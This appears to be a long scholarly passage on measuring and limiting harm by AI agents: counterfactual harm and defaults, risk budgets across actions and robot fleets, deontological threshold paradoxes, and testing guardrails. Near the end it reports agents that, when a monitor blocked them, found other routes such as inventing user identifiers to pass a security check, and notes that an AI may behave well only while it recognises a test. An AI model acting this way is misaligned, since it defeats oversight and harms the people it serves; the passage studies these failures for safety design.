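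Beckers and colleagues use being cured as the default for both treatments. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients before the disease can, so it is the actual cause of all those deaths, including the ones that the disease would have caused later. Its harm is 20 percent. After treatment 1, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of patients die of the disease. Treatment 2 would have saved 80 percent of them, so choosing treatment 1 caused those deaths. The harm of treatment 1 is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent, which excludes the 4 percent of patients who would have died under either treatment.

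The same method gives the harm of treating no one. Half of the patients die, and only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent of these would have died whichever treatment they received, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.92 = 46 percent.

| | Survival | Harm with no treatment as default action | Harm with being cured as default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

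Treatment 1 is better than treatment 2 under both accounts, but the accounts differ sharply over no treatment. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody, so refusing to treat looks better than treatment 2. For an agent that maximises U − λh, this happens only if λ is above 3, since no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. Richens and colleagues use larger values of λ, 10 and 100, when they apply their method to doses of an antipsychotic drug, because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

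The objection is more serious for a limit on expected harm. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and treatment 1 is unavailable. The only choice that complies is to leave patients untreated, and half of them die instead of the fifth who would die if treated.

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) raise a similar problem for any rule that weights harm more heavily than benefit. Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death, but can switch to a game with a 1 in 7 chance. If the outcomes of the two games are independent, the probability that switching kills a player who would otherwise have lived is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the probability that it saves one who would otherwise have died is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. An agent that gives harm more than 1.2 times the weight of benefit will therefore refuse to switch to the safer game.

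*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends such weights by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. About 83 percent of arrested people would avoid rearrest if released and 86 percent if the judge required cash bail, and preferring release no longer seems absurd. But bail is itself a burden, and a judge can count that burden directly without giving extra weight to harm. One of Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedies is to evaluate each game by its probability of death rather than by what would have happened to a particular player, which makes the safer game preferable.

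Richens and colleagues reply to Beckers and colleagues that a default action is only a point of comparison, and need not be harmless or right. If the guidelines prescribe treatment 1, designers can make that the default, and withholding treatment then has an expected harm of 0.3. They also criticise the 16 percent figure, because treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. It counts as harmful only because another treatment would have suited some patients better, which the doctor could not have known. Using the default utility as a limit can also cause paralysis again, since with a threshold of 10 percent every row in the table would fail, including the best available choice.

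Using accepted practice as the default action avoids rewarding neglect or setting an impossible standard. However, following accepted practice then always counts as harmless. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. Compared with the guidelines, the doctor did no harm. Designers who use this default therefore also need to check the practice against a different baseline, such as doing nothing.

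### What trial data leave open

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under two treatments. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 50 percent of patients survive without it and 80 percent with it. These rates are compatible with any harm from 0 to 20 percent, because the patients it kills might all have died anyway or might all have lived. The figure of 10 percent assumes independence. A trial of treatment 1 would give the same survival rates, so only knowledge of how the treatments work can distinguish them. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) makes the general point that expected counterfactual loss depends on the unknown joint distribution of outcomes, whereas ordinary expected loss does not. A cautious inspector would use the upper bound, 20 percent for both treatments.

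For some systems, weaker assumptions are enough. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives an expert a short list of possible answers to choose from. The list can improve accuracy on average, but it does harm when an expert who would have been right without it gets the answer wrong. If an expert who can find the right answer on a long list can always find it on a shorter one, harm occurs only when the software leaves out an answer that the expert would have got right. Designers can then count those cases before anyone uses the software. They can't verify this assumption, but they can test a weaker one about average success rates, which gives upper and lower bounds on the harm. In experiments with human predictions, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between limiting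 this harm and improving accuracy.

Measuring the amount of harm also avoids a problem with counting the people harmed. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented tuberculosis example in which strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones, yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment. A doctor who compares treatments in pairs can therefore prefer strong antibiotics to no treatment, weak to strong, and no treatment to weak. This cycle arises because a slight loss counts as much as a death. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead. Maximising U − λh with one fixed default also rules out a cycle, because it gives each treatment a single score.

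### A lower default reverses the choice

Beckers and colleagues use a choice between medication and surgery to show how much the choice of d matters. Medication keeps the patient stable (utility 0.5). Surgery cures the patient (utility 1) with probability 1 − p and kills the patient (utility 0) with probability p. Maximising expected utility favours surgery if p is below 0.5.

If the patient finds anything short of full health unacceptable, the default d is 1. Beckers and colleagues give the expected harm as 0.5 for medication and p for surgery, which compares each outcome only with the default. Their full definition also compares it with the outcome of the other treatment. Medication then harms only patients whom surgery would have cured, by 0.5 each, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). Surgery harms those it kills, who lose the 0.5 they would have had on medication, so its expected harm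 is 0.5p. On either calculation, surgery has the lower expected harm if p is below 0.5.

Now suppose the patient has taken the medication for some time and is used to it, so that d is 0.5. Medication then does no harm, and an agent that minimises expected harm will choose it however small p is. With p at 1 percent, the figures under the full definition are:

| | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
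| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Expected harm if d = 1 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Expected harm if d = 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |

Lowering the default doesn't change the harm of surgery, but it reduces the harm of medication because missing a cure no longer counts as a loss.

Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it reflects the idea that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. That is plausible if surgery kills one patient in five, but much less so if it kills one in a million. Limiting harm is more moderate than minimising it. With d at 0.5 and a limit of 0.01, both options comply when p is 1 percent, so the agent can choose surgery for its higher utility. With d at 1, the same limit would forbid medication, and surgery too if p were above 2 percent.

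Another drawback of basing the default on what people are used to is that people who have lived with untreated pain for years may expect little relief. An agent that leaves them in pain would then be counted as doing them no harm. Whoever sets the default has to decide what people are entitled to, and can't base that decision only on what they are used to.

### Small probabilities on the road

In a driving example from Beckers and colleagues, the maker of a driverless car must choose the car's usual speed. The probability of a fatal accident per trip is 1 in a million at the speed limit and 1 in 2 million at 80 percent of the limit. Arriving quickly has a utility of 1, arriving a little later 0.9, and dying −1,000,000. The expected utility is about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed.

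Expected harm gives the same ranking. With a default of 1, driving at the limit has an expected harm of about 0.5, from the deaths that the lower speed would have prevented, and driving slowly has an expected harm of about 0.1, from the delay. But in the example, most people want a car that drives at the limit, even after hearing these numbers.

To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues replace each probability p with a weight w(p):

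weighted expected harm = Σ w(pᵢ) · hᵢ.

If w turns 1 in 2 million into 0 and near-certainty into 1, the faster car's harm falls to 0 while the slower car's stays at 0.1. People can also give small probabilities too much weight. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Beckers and colleagues cite Gigerenzer's observation that this caused a significant net increase in deaths. A common explanation is that people underweight risks they know from experience and overweight those they know only from descriptions, though a recent bad experience can reverse this.

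Such weights may predict which car people will buy, but they are a poor justification for a limit. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500. The weighting leaves the 500 extra deaths out of the calculation but doesn't prevent any of them. The same habit that makes people ignore the danger of driving led them to take more of that risk after the attacks.

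The weighting also depends on how a modeller divides up the possibilities. If a 1 in 1,000 risk consists of 2,000 different accidents, each with a 1 in 2 million probability, the total weight is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes a related defect: weights that depend only on each outcome's own probability don't add up to 1 unless they equal the probabilities. Quiggin's 1982 rank-dependent theory fixes this by making the weights also depend on each outcome's rank from worst to best. This makes the weights consistent but doesn't show that anyone ought to use them.

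Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may accept more risk from driving because they value it as part of normal life, and not merely because they misjudge the danger. This could justify the higher tolerance, but the paper leaves policymakers to decide how much it should count. Designers who agree can include that value explicitly by giving quick arrival a higher utility or by setting a higher limit for ordinary travel. In the example, the faster car would be the better choice if the time saved were worth more than 0.5 per trip instead of 0.1. Passengers and regulators could then dispute that number without altering the probability of death, which would still be based on the evidence.

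### Should the limit apply to expected harm?

Without weights, a limit on expected harm does not distinguish rare catastrophes from frequent small harms, as the gas cylinder example showed. With the units given at the start of this section, a robot could stop causing bruises, double its risk of killing someone and still have the same expected harm.

The encyclopedia's entry on risk gives a harder case. One option carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die, and another carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first option and 0.0005 for the second, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose the second. A limit of 0.0007 expected deaths would also forbid the first option and allow the second. Many people would prefer the first, and the entry treats disproportionate caution about large disasters as morally reasonable,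 although the expected-utility rule excludes it.

Defenders of expectation can point to the results of repeated choices. If an agent faced this choice a million times, always taking the single-death option would kill about 1,000 people. Always taking the other option would cause about ten disasters and kill about 500. Avoiding the disasters would therefore mean about 500 more deaths.

John Harsanyi's argument for maximising expected utility supports the same choice from each person's point of view. He imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing who they would be in it, with an equal chance of being anyone. In a town of 1,000 people, the single-death option would give each person a 1 in a million chance of dying, and the fifty-death option a 1 in 2 million chance, so everyone would have a reason to prefer the second. An objection in the encyclopedia's entry is that people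 making real decisions about risk usually know something about their own position. There is also a dispute over whether the risks to different people may be added up at all.

Some of the disagreement is about how to measure the harm. The comparison assumes that fifty deaths are fifty times as bad as one, but fifty deaths at once may also destroy a village or overwhelm its hospital. If designers count such a disaster as worse than 100 single deaths, the single-death option will be better on expected harm too.

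The argument from repetition is weaker for disasters that an agent can cause only once. If the first one destroys the town, there are no later trials to average over. Even for smaller disasters, an agent that makes only a few such choices will probably never see the long-run average. A limit on expected harm therefore works best for injuries frequent enough to count, with a separate threshold on the probability of a catastrophe. For the delivery robot, designers might allow 0.025 units of expected harm per trip and also require that the probability of killing anyone stay below 1 in a million. Causing fewer bruises would then not allow the robot to exceed the limit on the risk of death.

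## Does the limit cover one action, a whole run or every copy?

A delivery robot that keeps its risk of killing anyone below 1 in a million per trip may make thousands of trips a year, and its manufacturer may sell thousands of copies. The same threshold permits very different amounts of harm depending on whether it applies to each action, each run, or all runs of all copies together.

### How small risks accumulate

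Suppose each action causes harm with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. One action is harmless with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them causes harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent takes 25 actions and each has a 0.1 chance of causing harm, the chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07, so the agent has about a 0.93 chance of causing harm. If the chance is 0.01 per action, the agent has about a 0.22 chance of causing harm within 25 actions, and this passes 0.5 at the 69th action.

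If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million independent runs have about a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once. This probability is below 100 percent even though the expected number of harmful runs is 1, because some batches of a million runs contain two or more harmful ones and about 37 percent contain none.

The formula holds only if the failures are independent, and copies of one AI system often share faults. Suppose a million runs all rely on the same line of code, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and every run causes harm if it is. The probability of any harm is one in a million, the same as for a single run. The expected number of harmful runs is 1, as it would be if each run failed independently with that probability. Dependence between failures therefore changes the probability of any harm, but not the expected number of harmful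 runs.

### Dividing up a risk budget

Designers can also start from the total risk they will accept and divide it among the actions. This total is a *risk budget*. The division relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one harm is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(at least one harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The sum counts a run with two harmful actions twice, so it can overstate the probability of harm but never understate it. The probability for a run of 25 actions therefore stays under 0.01 if the probability for each action stays under 0.0004, whether or not the failures are independent. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the inequality to split one limit on a whole plan into separate limits, which the controller adjusts as it runs.

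An agent with no fixed stopping point can't have equal shares, because any constant share eventually adds up to more than the budget. The shares have to shrink, for example by halving at each step from 0.005 to 0.0025 to 0.00125 and so on, so that their sum never exceeds 0.01. *RECREG* (2026) analyses a shield that switches between a task policy and a safe backup policy. It proves that the whole run meets the limit if the shares for all future steps sum to at most ε and the backup alone meets the limit from every starting state. The guarantee covers an endless run, but an agent with shrinking shares has to become ever more cautious.

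Equal shares also waste much of the budget. Suppose 20 of the robot's 25 actions are on quiet pavements, with a risk of 0.00005 each, and five are road crossings, with a risk of 0.0015 each. The total risk is 0.0085, which is within the budget of 0.01, but an equal share of 0.0004 per action would forbid every crossing. Allowing 0.0018 for each crossing and 0.00005 for each pavement action adds up to the same budget and permits the trip.

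*Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes several ways to find a better division of the allowed risk among constraints. A planner can find the best route for one division, improve the division for that route, and repeat. It can also move risk from constraints that don't affect the plan to those that do. Choosing the route and the division together is harder because the problem is no longer convex, so fast standard methods may miss the best solution.

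Even a good division can be too strict if failures tend to coincide. According to *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), Boole's inequality is exact when no two failures can happen in the same run, and loosest when the failures always happen together. For a robot with 25 independent risks of 0.0004, the inequality gives a total of 0.01, close to the true total of 0.00995. If all 25 risks come from the same worn brake cable, the true total is only 0.0004, and the inequality overstates it by a factor of 25. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) criticises methods based on the inequality for neglecting such correlations.

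The 2014 paper treats the problem as small in practice, because a collision at one moment doesn't usually imply collisions at others. This reasoning is less convincing for an agent that answers mail and places orders. If it has misread its instructions, it will probably repeat the mistake until somebody notices. But the sum is still the expected number of harmful actions, so a budget that is too strict for limiting the chance of any harm can be exactly right for limiting the expected number of harms.

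### Spending the budget or renewing it

Suppose the robot starts with a risk budget of 0.01 and makes a crossing with a risk of 0.004, and nobody gets hurt. If the risk of each crossing is subtracted from the budget, 0.006 remains. If the budget resets after each harmless step, the robot has 0.01 again.

If an agent's risk budget of 0.01 is renewed at each of 25 steps and the agent uses it in full each time, it has a 22 percent probability of causing harm. The shield that allowed the risky action B at all four stages has the same flaw. Renewal still has some appeal, because the danger of the earlier crossing is over, and people who drove home safely yesterday don't usually think they must drive more carefully today.

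A robot that replans continually can exceed the risk limit for a whole run even if every plan stays within its share. It plans only a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* how this can happen when each plan's share of the total is proportional to its length. If the limit is 0.01 over 100 steps and each plan covers ten steps, each plan may carry a risk of 0.001. The planner can put all of that risk into the first step, carry out that step and receive another 0.001 for the next plan. After 100 steps the total may reach 0.1, ten times the limit. In general, the total can be as high as the limit multiplied by the number of steps in each plan.

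Their algorithm subtracts the risk of each step from the budget. It also sets aside enough to cover an emergency stop, and brakes if no plan fits within what is left. Designers can let the budget grow at a fixed rate, so that the permitted risk over T steps is

ρ₀ + δT,

where ρ₀ is the initial amount and δ the amount added per step. With δ = 0 this is a limit for one task, and with ρ₀ = 0 it limits the rate of harm, such as one collision per million steps. In two simulated driving tests, Huang and colleagues found the method both safer and less conservative than strong alternatives, and they also ran it on a heavy truck.

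*ProSh* (2025) instead gives each state a budget, which limits the expected *discounted* harm the agent may cause from that state onward. Discounting makes later harm count for less, so at 1 percent per step, an injury at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of an injury now. This suits many kinds of reward but is hard to justify for injuries, since a later injury is no less serious for the person hurt.

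A spent budget is right for a limit on a whole run, and a growing budget is right for a limit on a rate. A renewed budget amounts to a limit on each action, and designers who choose one should report it that way. Neither a spent nor a growing budget stops the agent from using all the risk it has available on one reckless step, so designers may also want a ceiling for each step. How high that ceiling should be later in a run is unsettled. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) applies a limit at every later point of a plan but uses the same value throughout, noting that nobody seems to have worked out how the limit should vary.

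### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

Some moral theories contain absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing an innocent person whatever good it would do. One way for such a theory to avoid paralysis is to apply the ban only if the probability of breaking it exceeds a threshold t. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that this leads to contradictory advice.

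The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells their case. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. The theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but forbids killing someone who is a danger only by accident, and nobody can tell which the skiers are. If each is innocent with probability p, independently of the other, the probability that at least one is innocent is

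1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

Let t be 0.1 and p be 0.08. The threshold permits shooting either skier alone, at a risk of 0.08, but forbids shooting both, at a risk of about 0.154. Judging each shot separately would permit both shots. But a good enough marksman might kill both skiers with one bullet, and that single act would be over the threshold. It seems absurd to permit shooting both with two bullets but forbid it with one.

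Such a threshold violates a principle stated in Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). The principle is that if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one defuses the bomb but cutting both sets it off.

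Huemer uses the criminal trial as an example. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to punish the innocent, and a court convicts only if the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of t. That is extremely cautious for one defendant, but after roughly a thousand convictions at that risk, the probability that the court has punished an innocent person passes t. A limit on the cumulative risk would then forbid further trials or require more certainty in each one.

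He also asks whose acts such a total should include. If it includes everyone's, the proof needed for a conviction rises with every trial held anywhere. If it includes only one's own, a juror who once voted to convict someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence may need far more certainty in the next trial than another juror in that trial. Seth Lazar describes a reason to be less strict. If repeated small risks of serious harm were impermissible because some will eventually lead to harm, many activities that most people accept would be impermissible too.

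A risk budget avoids the contradiction by rejecting the independence that Huemer's principle requires. The second crossing is acceptable only if the first leaves enough of the budget, just as someone may be able to afford either of two coats but not both. The unfairness between jurors is a weaker objection when the budget covers copies of a robot. Jurors are separate people with separate duties, whereas one manufacturer decides how all the copies behave and can fix their shares in advance, so a risk taken by one robot doesn't tighten the limit on another.

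### Three replies to the paradox

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold by applying it to each individual's risk. If the prohibition exists because of what an individual may object to, the threshold should limit the risk to each individual. In the skier case, each skier's probability of being wrongly killed is 0.08, which is below the threshold however many bullets are used. The encyclopedia's entry reports two problems with this defence. Several small risks to the same person can still add up to more than t, and an act can stay under everyone's individual threshold by spreading its risk over many people.

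Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, begins with one possible source of a threshold, *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the second pays more on heads. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend but could go to a game instead. If keeping a promise ranks above everything else and breaking one ranks below everything else, helping dominates going to the game once the probability of having promised reaches 0.5. Tarsney treats 0.5 as a minimum standard, since a judge should hardly feel free to punish someone who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent.

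Dominance compares the options within one choice. Tarsney adds that prohibitions also apply to each choice separately, so a combination of choices has no risk of its own that could exceed a threshold. Shooting both skiers is therefore permissible, even with one bullet, because the marksman still decides about each of them. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is one choice and its risk is 0.154. Shooting both would then be permissible only for someone who could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney accepts as a drawback.

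A limit on each action alone leaves a loophole, because software developers can meet it by having an AI agent divide its work into smaller actions. Suppose an agent has to delete 1,000 old files from a company's server, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one that somebody needs. A single command that deletes them all has about a 10 percent chance of destroying a needed file, so it violates a limit of 1 percent per action. Deleting the files one at a time satisfies the limit, because each deletion carries only a 0.01 percent risk, but the total risk is the same.

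Tarsney also argues against budgets, because it seems implausible that one person may take a risk while another may not, merely because the second has used up more of a lifetime's "moral risk budget". That is a fair objection for people, but a machine's budget can be part of what its designers promised the public, and an agent that has used up its budget can hand the task to a person or another machine.

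Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the problem arises for any rule that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, permits some risks, and forbids some others even when the harm isn't certain. Such a rule can permit every act in a series but forbid a single equivalent act, because the permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one. To be consistent, a rule has to compare the available options.

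He describes two that do. One puts avoiding wrongs first and uses benefits only to break ties, so the slightest extra risk of a wrong outweighs any benefit. The other caps the value of benefits below the badness of the wrong. The encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with a value of at most 100 for saving any number of lives and −1,000 for killing an innocent person, so a large enough benefit can justify a risk of up to 10 percent.

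Suppose shooting one skier carries a 0.05 risk of killing an innocent person, and saving one group is worth 80. The risk subtracts 50, so shooting one skier scores 80 − 50 = 30. Because of the ceiling, saving both groups might be worth only 95, so shooting both skiers scores 95 − 100 = −5. The rule therefore permits shooting one skier but not both, whether shooting both takes one bullet or two. A drawback is that saving the second group adds only 15 to the total because the first group survives. Lee-Stronach defends such ceilings by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong, but this may not justify giving the second group's lives less weight.

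### The same person or different people

A limit on the risk to each person suits an agent whose actions endanger different people. If a robot passes 1,000 strangers once each, every stranger bears one small risk, which the other 999 encounters don't increase. Each encounter does raise the probability that somebody gets hurt, but whether anyone can complain about that depends on whether risks to different people may be added together.

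With repeated risks to one person, the reply from Aboodi, Borer and Enoch offers no way out, and judging each choice separately would ignore the problem. Huemer thinks such cases are rarer than risks to different people, but for AI agents they are common. Suppose a care robot lifts a patient four times a day, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fall each time. Over a year of 1,460 lifts, the patient's risk is about 1.4 percent. To keep it below 1 in 1,000, the risk per lift would have to fall to about 1 in 1.5 million. The patient needs a budget that the robot spends:

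Σ pᵢⱼ ≤ εⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the risk that action i imposes on person j, and the sum covers every action that endangers that person within the horizon. Lee-Stronach's requirement to compare options is useful here too, because the patient also benefits from the lifts. If the alternative is a year in bed with a higher risk of pneumonia, exceeding the budget may be better for the patient than keeping to it.

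The actions may come from different copies. Someone who lives on a busy street might pass 50 delivery robots a day. If each encounter carries a 1 in 10 million risk of harm, the resident's risk over a year is about 1 in 550. No single robot can detect this total risk from its own record, and tracking every pedestrian would be intrusive. The operator can instead set the limit for an assumed resident who meets far more robots than most people do.

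### For whom does the agent choose?

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats an artificial agent as a *moral proxy* that makes decisions on behalf of human beings. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear which people the agent represents. It might represent its user, who would otherwise have faced the choice, or designers and regulators, who determine the choices of many agents at once.

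In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number saved is 1 at the first accident and 1.5 at the second. A *risk-neutral* agent considers only the expected value, so it always picks the second. Many people would pick the first, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. The case for caution is stronger if the chance of saving three is 34 percent, but a risk-neutral agent would still pick the second, because the expected number saved is 1.02.

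Now suppose a designer must make 100 such choices at once, all in the same way. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling on the 50 percent chance saves 150 on average, with a probability below half a percent of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain rescue looks unreasonable for the designer.

In a second example, a self-driving car that stays in its lane has a 0.3 percent chance of killing a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, however, staying would kill 300 people on average. Changing lanes would kill 200 on average, with only about a 0.7 percent chance of killing more than 250.

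If the agent stands in for one user, it may be right to be cautious in each choice, but if it stands in for a designer who deploys many copies, it should be close to risk-neutral. Thoma argues that no design can take both points of view in the same decision. Taking the user's point of view respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and designers could offer a personal risk setting, but the total outcome will almost certainly be worse. Taking the designer's point of view improves the total, but it gives companies or governments control over choices individuals used to make and leaves users with results they would not have chosen.

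The user's attitude to risk should probably count for more when the user bears the risk. Thoma points out that overriding people's choices is paternalistic only if those choices were theirs to make. A purchasing agent that spends its owner's savings can reasonably be as cautious as the owner. Pedestrians have no reason to accept more danger because a robot's owner likes taking risks, or to accept more expected deaths because the owner is especially averse to killing two people at once.

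The designer's argument also depends on Thoma's assumption that the cases are independent. Suppose all 100 rescues rely on the same forecasting model, which is equally likely to be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. Always gambling then saves either 300 people or nobody. Repetition no longer makes the better average nearly certain, and the designer faces the same gamble as the single rescue centre, with 100 times the stakes. Risk neutrality across many copies is therefore most plausible when failures have separate causes.

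### Attaching the limit

Suppose a company operates 10,000 delivery robots, each making 20 trips a day, or 73 million trips a year. A limit of 0.01 on the probability of injury per trip would allow an average of 730,000 injurious trips a year. Reducing that average to 73 requires a limit of one in a million per trip. If each trip involves 25 actions, the average share per action is 4 in 100 million. Someone who set a limit for a single action by picking a number that seemed small would be unlikely to pick one this low. The company should therefore choose the yearly total first and derive the limits per trip and per action from it.

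For the whole fleet, that total should be an expected number of injuries. A limit on the probability of at least one injury is of little use, because that probability is close to 1 whether the fleet injures ten people a year or 10,000. Keeping it below 0.01 would require a risk of about 1 in 7 billion per trip, which would effectively ban the service. Whoever sets the total must also decide whether it grows with the fleet. If it is fixed, every new robot reduces the shares of the others, and if it grows, the company can raise the number of permitted injuries by selling more robots.

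A fleet of robots can stay within its total risk limit while concentrating the risk on one street, so the risk to each person who regularly meets the robots needs a separate limit. Within a trip, the robot needs a risk budget that shrinks with each action, and a limit on the risk of any single action.

A fault common to all the copies needs its own threshold. Suppose a software update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making every robot injure someone on its next trip. This adds only ten expected injuries to the yearly total, but if the fault occurred, it would cause 10,000 injuries in one day. The company can reduce this risk without changing how the robots drive by installing the update on 100 robots first.

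## How can an agent tell that it is under the limit?

The company with 10,000 delivery robots needs to keep the risk of injury at or below one in a million per trip. It can't observe that risk directly, but it can estimate the risk from test trips before the robots go out, or have a program estimate the risk of each action while a robot is working.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a robot makes N independent test trips and injures nobody. If its risk is p per trip, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which this probability is only 5 percent:

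(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

For large N, the solution is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trips the bound is about 1 percent. To show that the risk is below one in a million, the company needs about three million clean trips.

A single robot making 20 trips a day would take 411 years to complete 3 million test trips. The whole fleet could complete them in 15 days, but only by exposing the public to the risk the test is supposed to measure. If the real risk of injury were 1 in 10,000 per trip, the robots would injure about 300 people during the test.

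One injury during the test raises the bound from about 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the company would need 4.7 million trips instead of 3 million. These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson formula, which works for any number of failures. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) uses the formula to bound the failure rates of an agent's tools, such as a program that removes personal data from files.

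The 95 percent describes how reliable the test is, not how likely a particular robot is to be under the limit. A robot whose risk is just over the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing, so a company that tests 20 such designs should expect one to pass.

The calculation also assumes that test trips resemble real ones. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls such tests spot checks. They can show developers that they have a problem, but an AI that passes them may still be dangerous. Conditions may differ in use, and attackers may try things that the testers didn't. An AI may also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. More trials don't help with this last problem, since even three million clean tests are weak evidence of how such an AI will behave in use.

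### When the agent changes after the test

Developers change agents often, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a company can learn from the logs it already has. Suppose an agent takes four actions, which a monitor scores for danger at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The company wants to add a gate that ends the run before any action with a score above 0.94. It can tell from the log that the gate would have stopped this run before the third action. But if the log records only that the run caused harm, and not when, the company cannot tell whether the gate would have prevented it, because one of the first two actions may have caused the harm.

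A gate that refuses an action and lets the agent try again is harder to assess, because the old log contains no refusals and so doesn't show how the agent reacts to one. Zhao and colleagues tested two such gates on an agent that runs commands on a computer. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide on either gate. They then restarted only the runs that each gate would have interrupted, from saved copies of the computer's state. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. For gates that end the run, ignoring when the harm occurred raised the bound they could certify by a factor of up to 2.5. Their predictions failed when the agent's prompt mentioned the gate.

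A company can't work out the risk of an agent with a guardrail by subtracting the blocked actions from the number of unsafe actions it took without one, because the agent may respond to a block by looking for a way around it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions of agents that handle customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, they looked for others, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past a security check.

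### Why a guardrail should err on one side

Bengio's alternative to spot checks is to estimate the risk of each action when the agent proposes it, and to reject the action if the estimate is too high. No program can do this perfectly for every possible action. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for agents that write and run programs, no algorithmic guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one, because it would have to solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. A finite blacklist can't block every dangerous program either, because there are infinitely many.

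The proof does not rule out a guardrail that blocks all dangerous programs and some harmless ones. For a limit on probability, this means using an estimate that may overstate the risk but never understates it. If the estimate is at most ε, the real risk is too.

### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

Bengio and colleagues look for an estimate of this kind that a machine could learn from data. They imagine a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory of the world. The theories fit the evidence equally well, and one is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member with the right theory may be outvoted. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate can't be lower than that member's.

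In practice, theories are not all equally plausible, and one of them will usually predict disaster. Each theory therefore gets a *posterior weight*, its plausibility given the data. This is proportional to its prior weight (its plausibility before the data) multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data, so theories that predicted the data poorly lose weight to those that predicted them better.

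The simpler of the paper's two main results requires data that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so that every observation comes from the same unchanging source and none affects the others. Let w(τ) be the posterior weight of theory τ, and h(τ) the probability of harm that it predicts for the proposed action. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ for which w · h is highest. If τ* is the true theory, then

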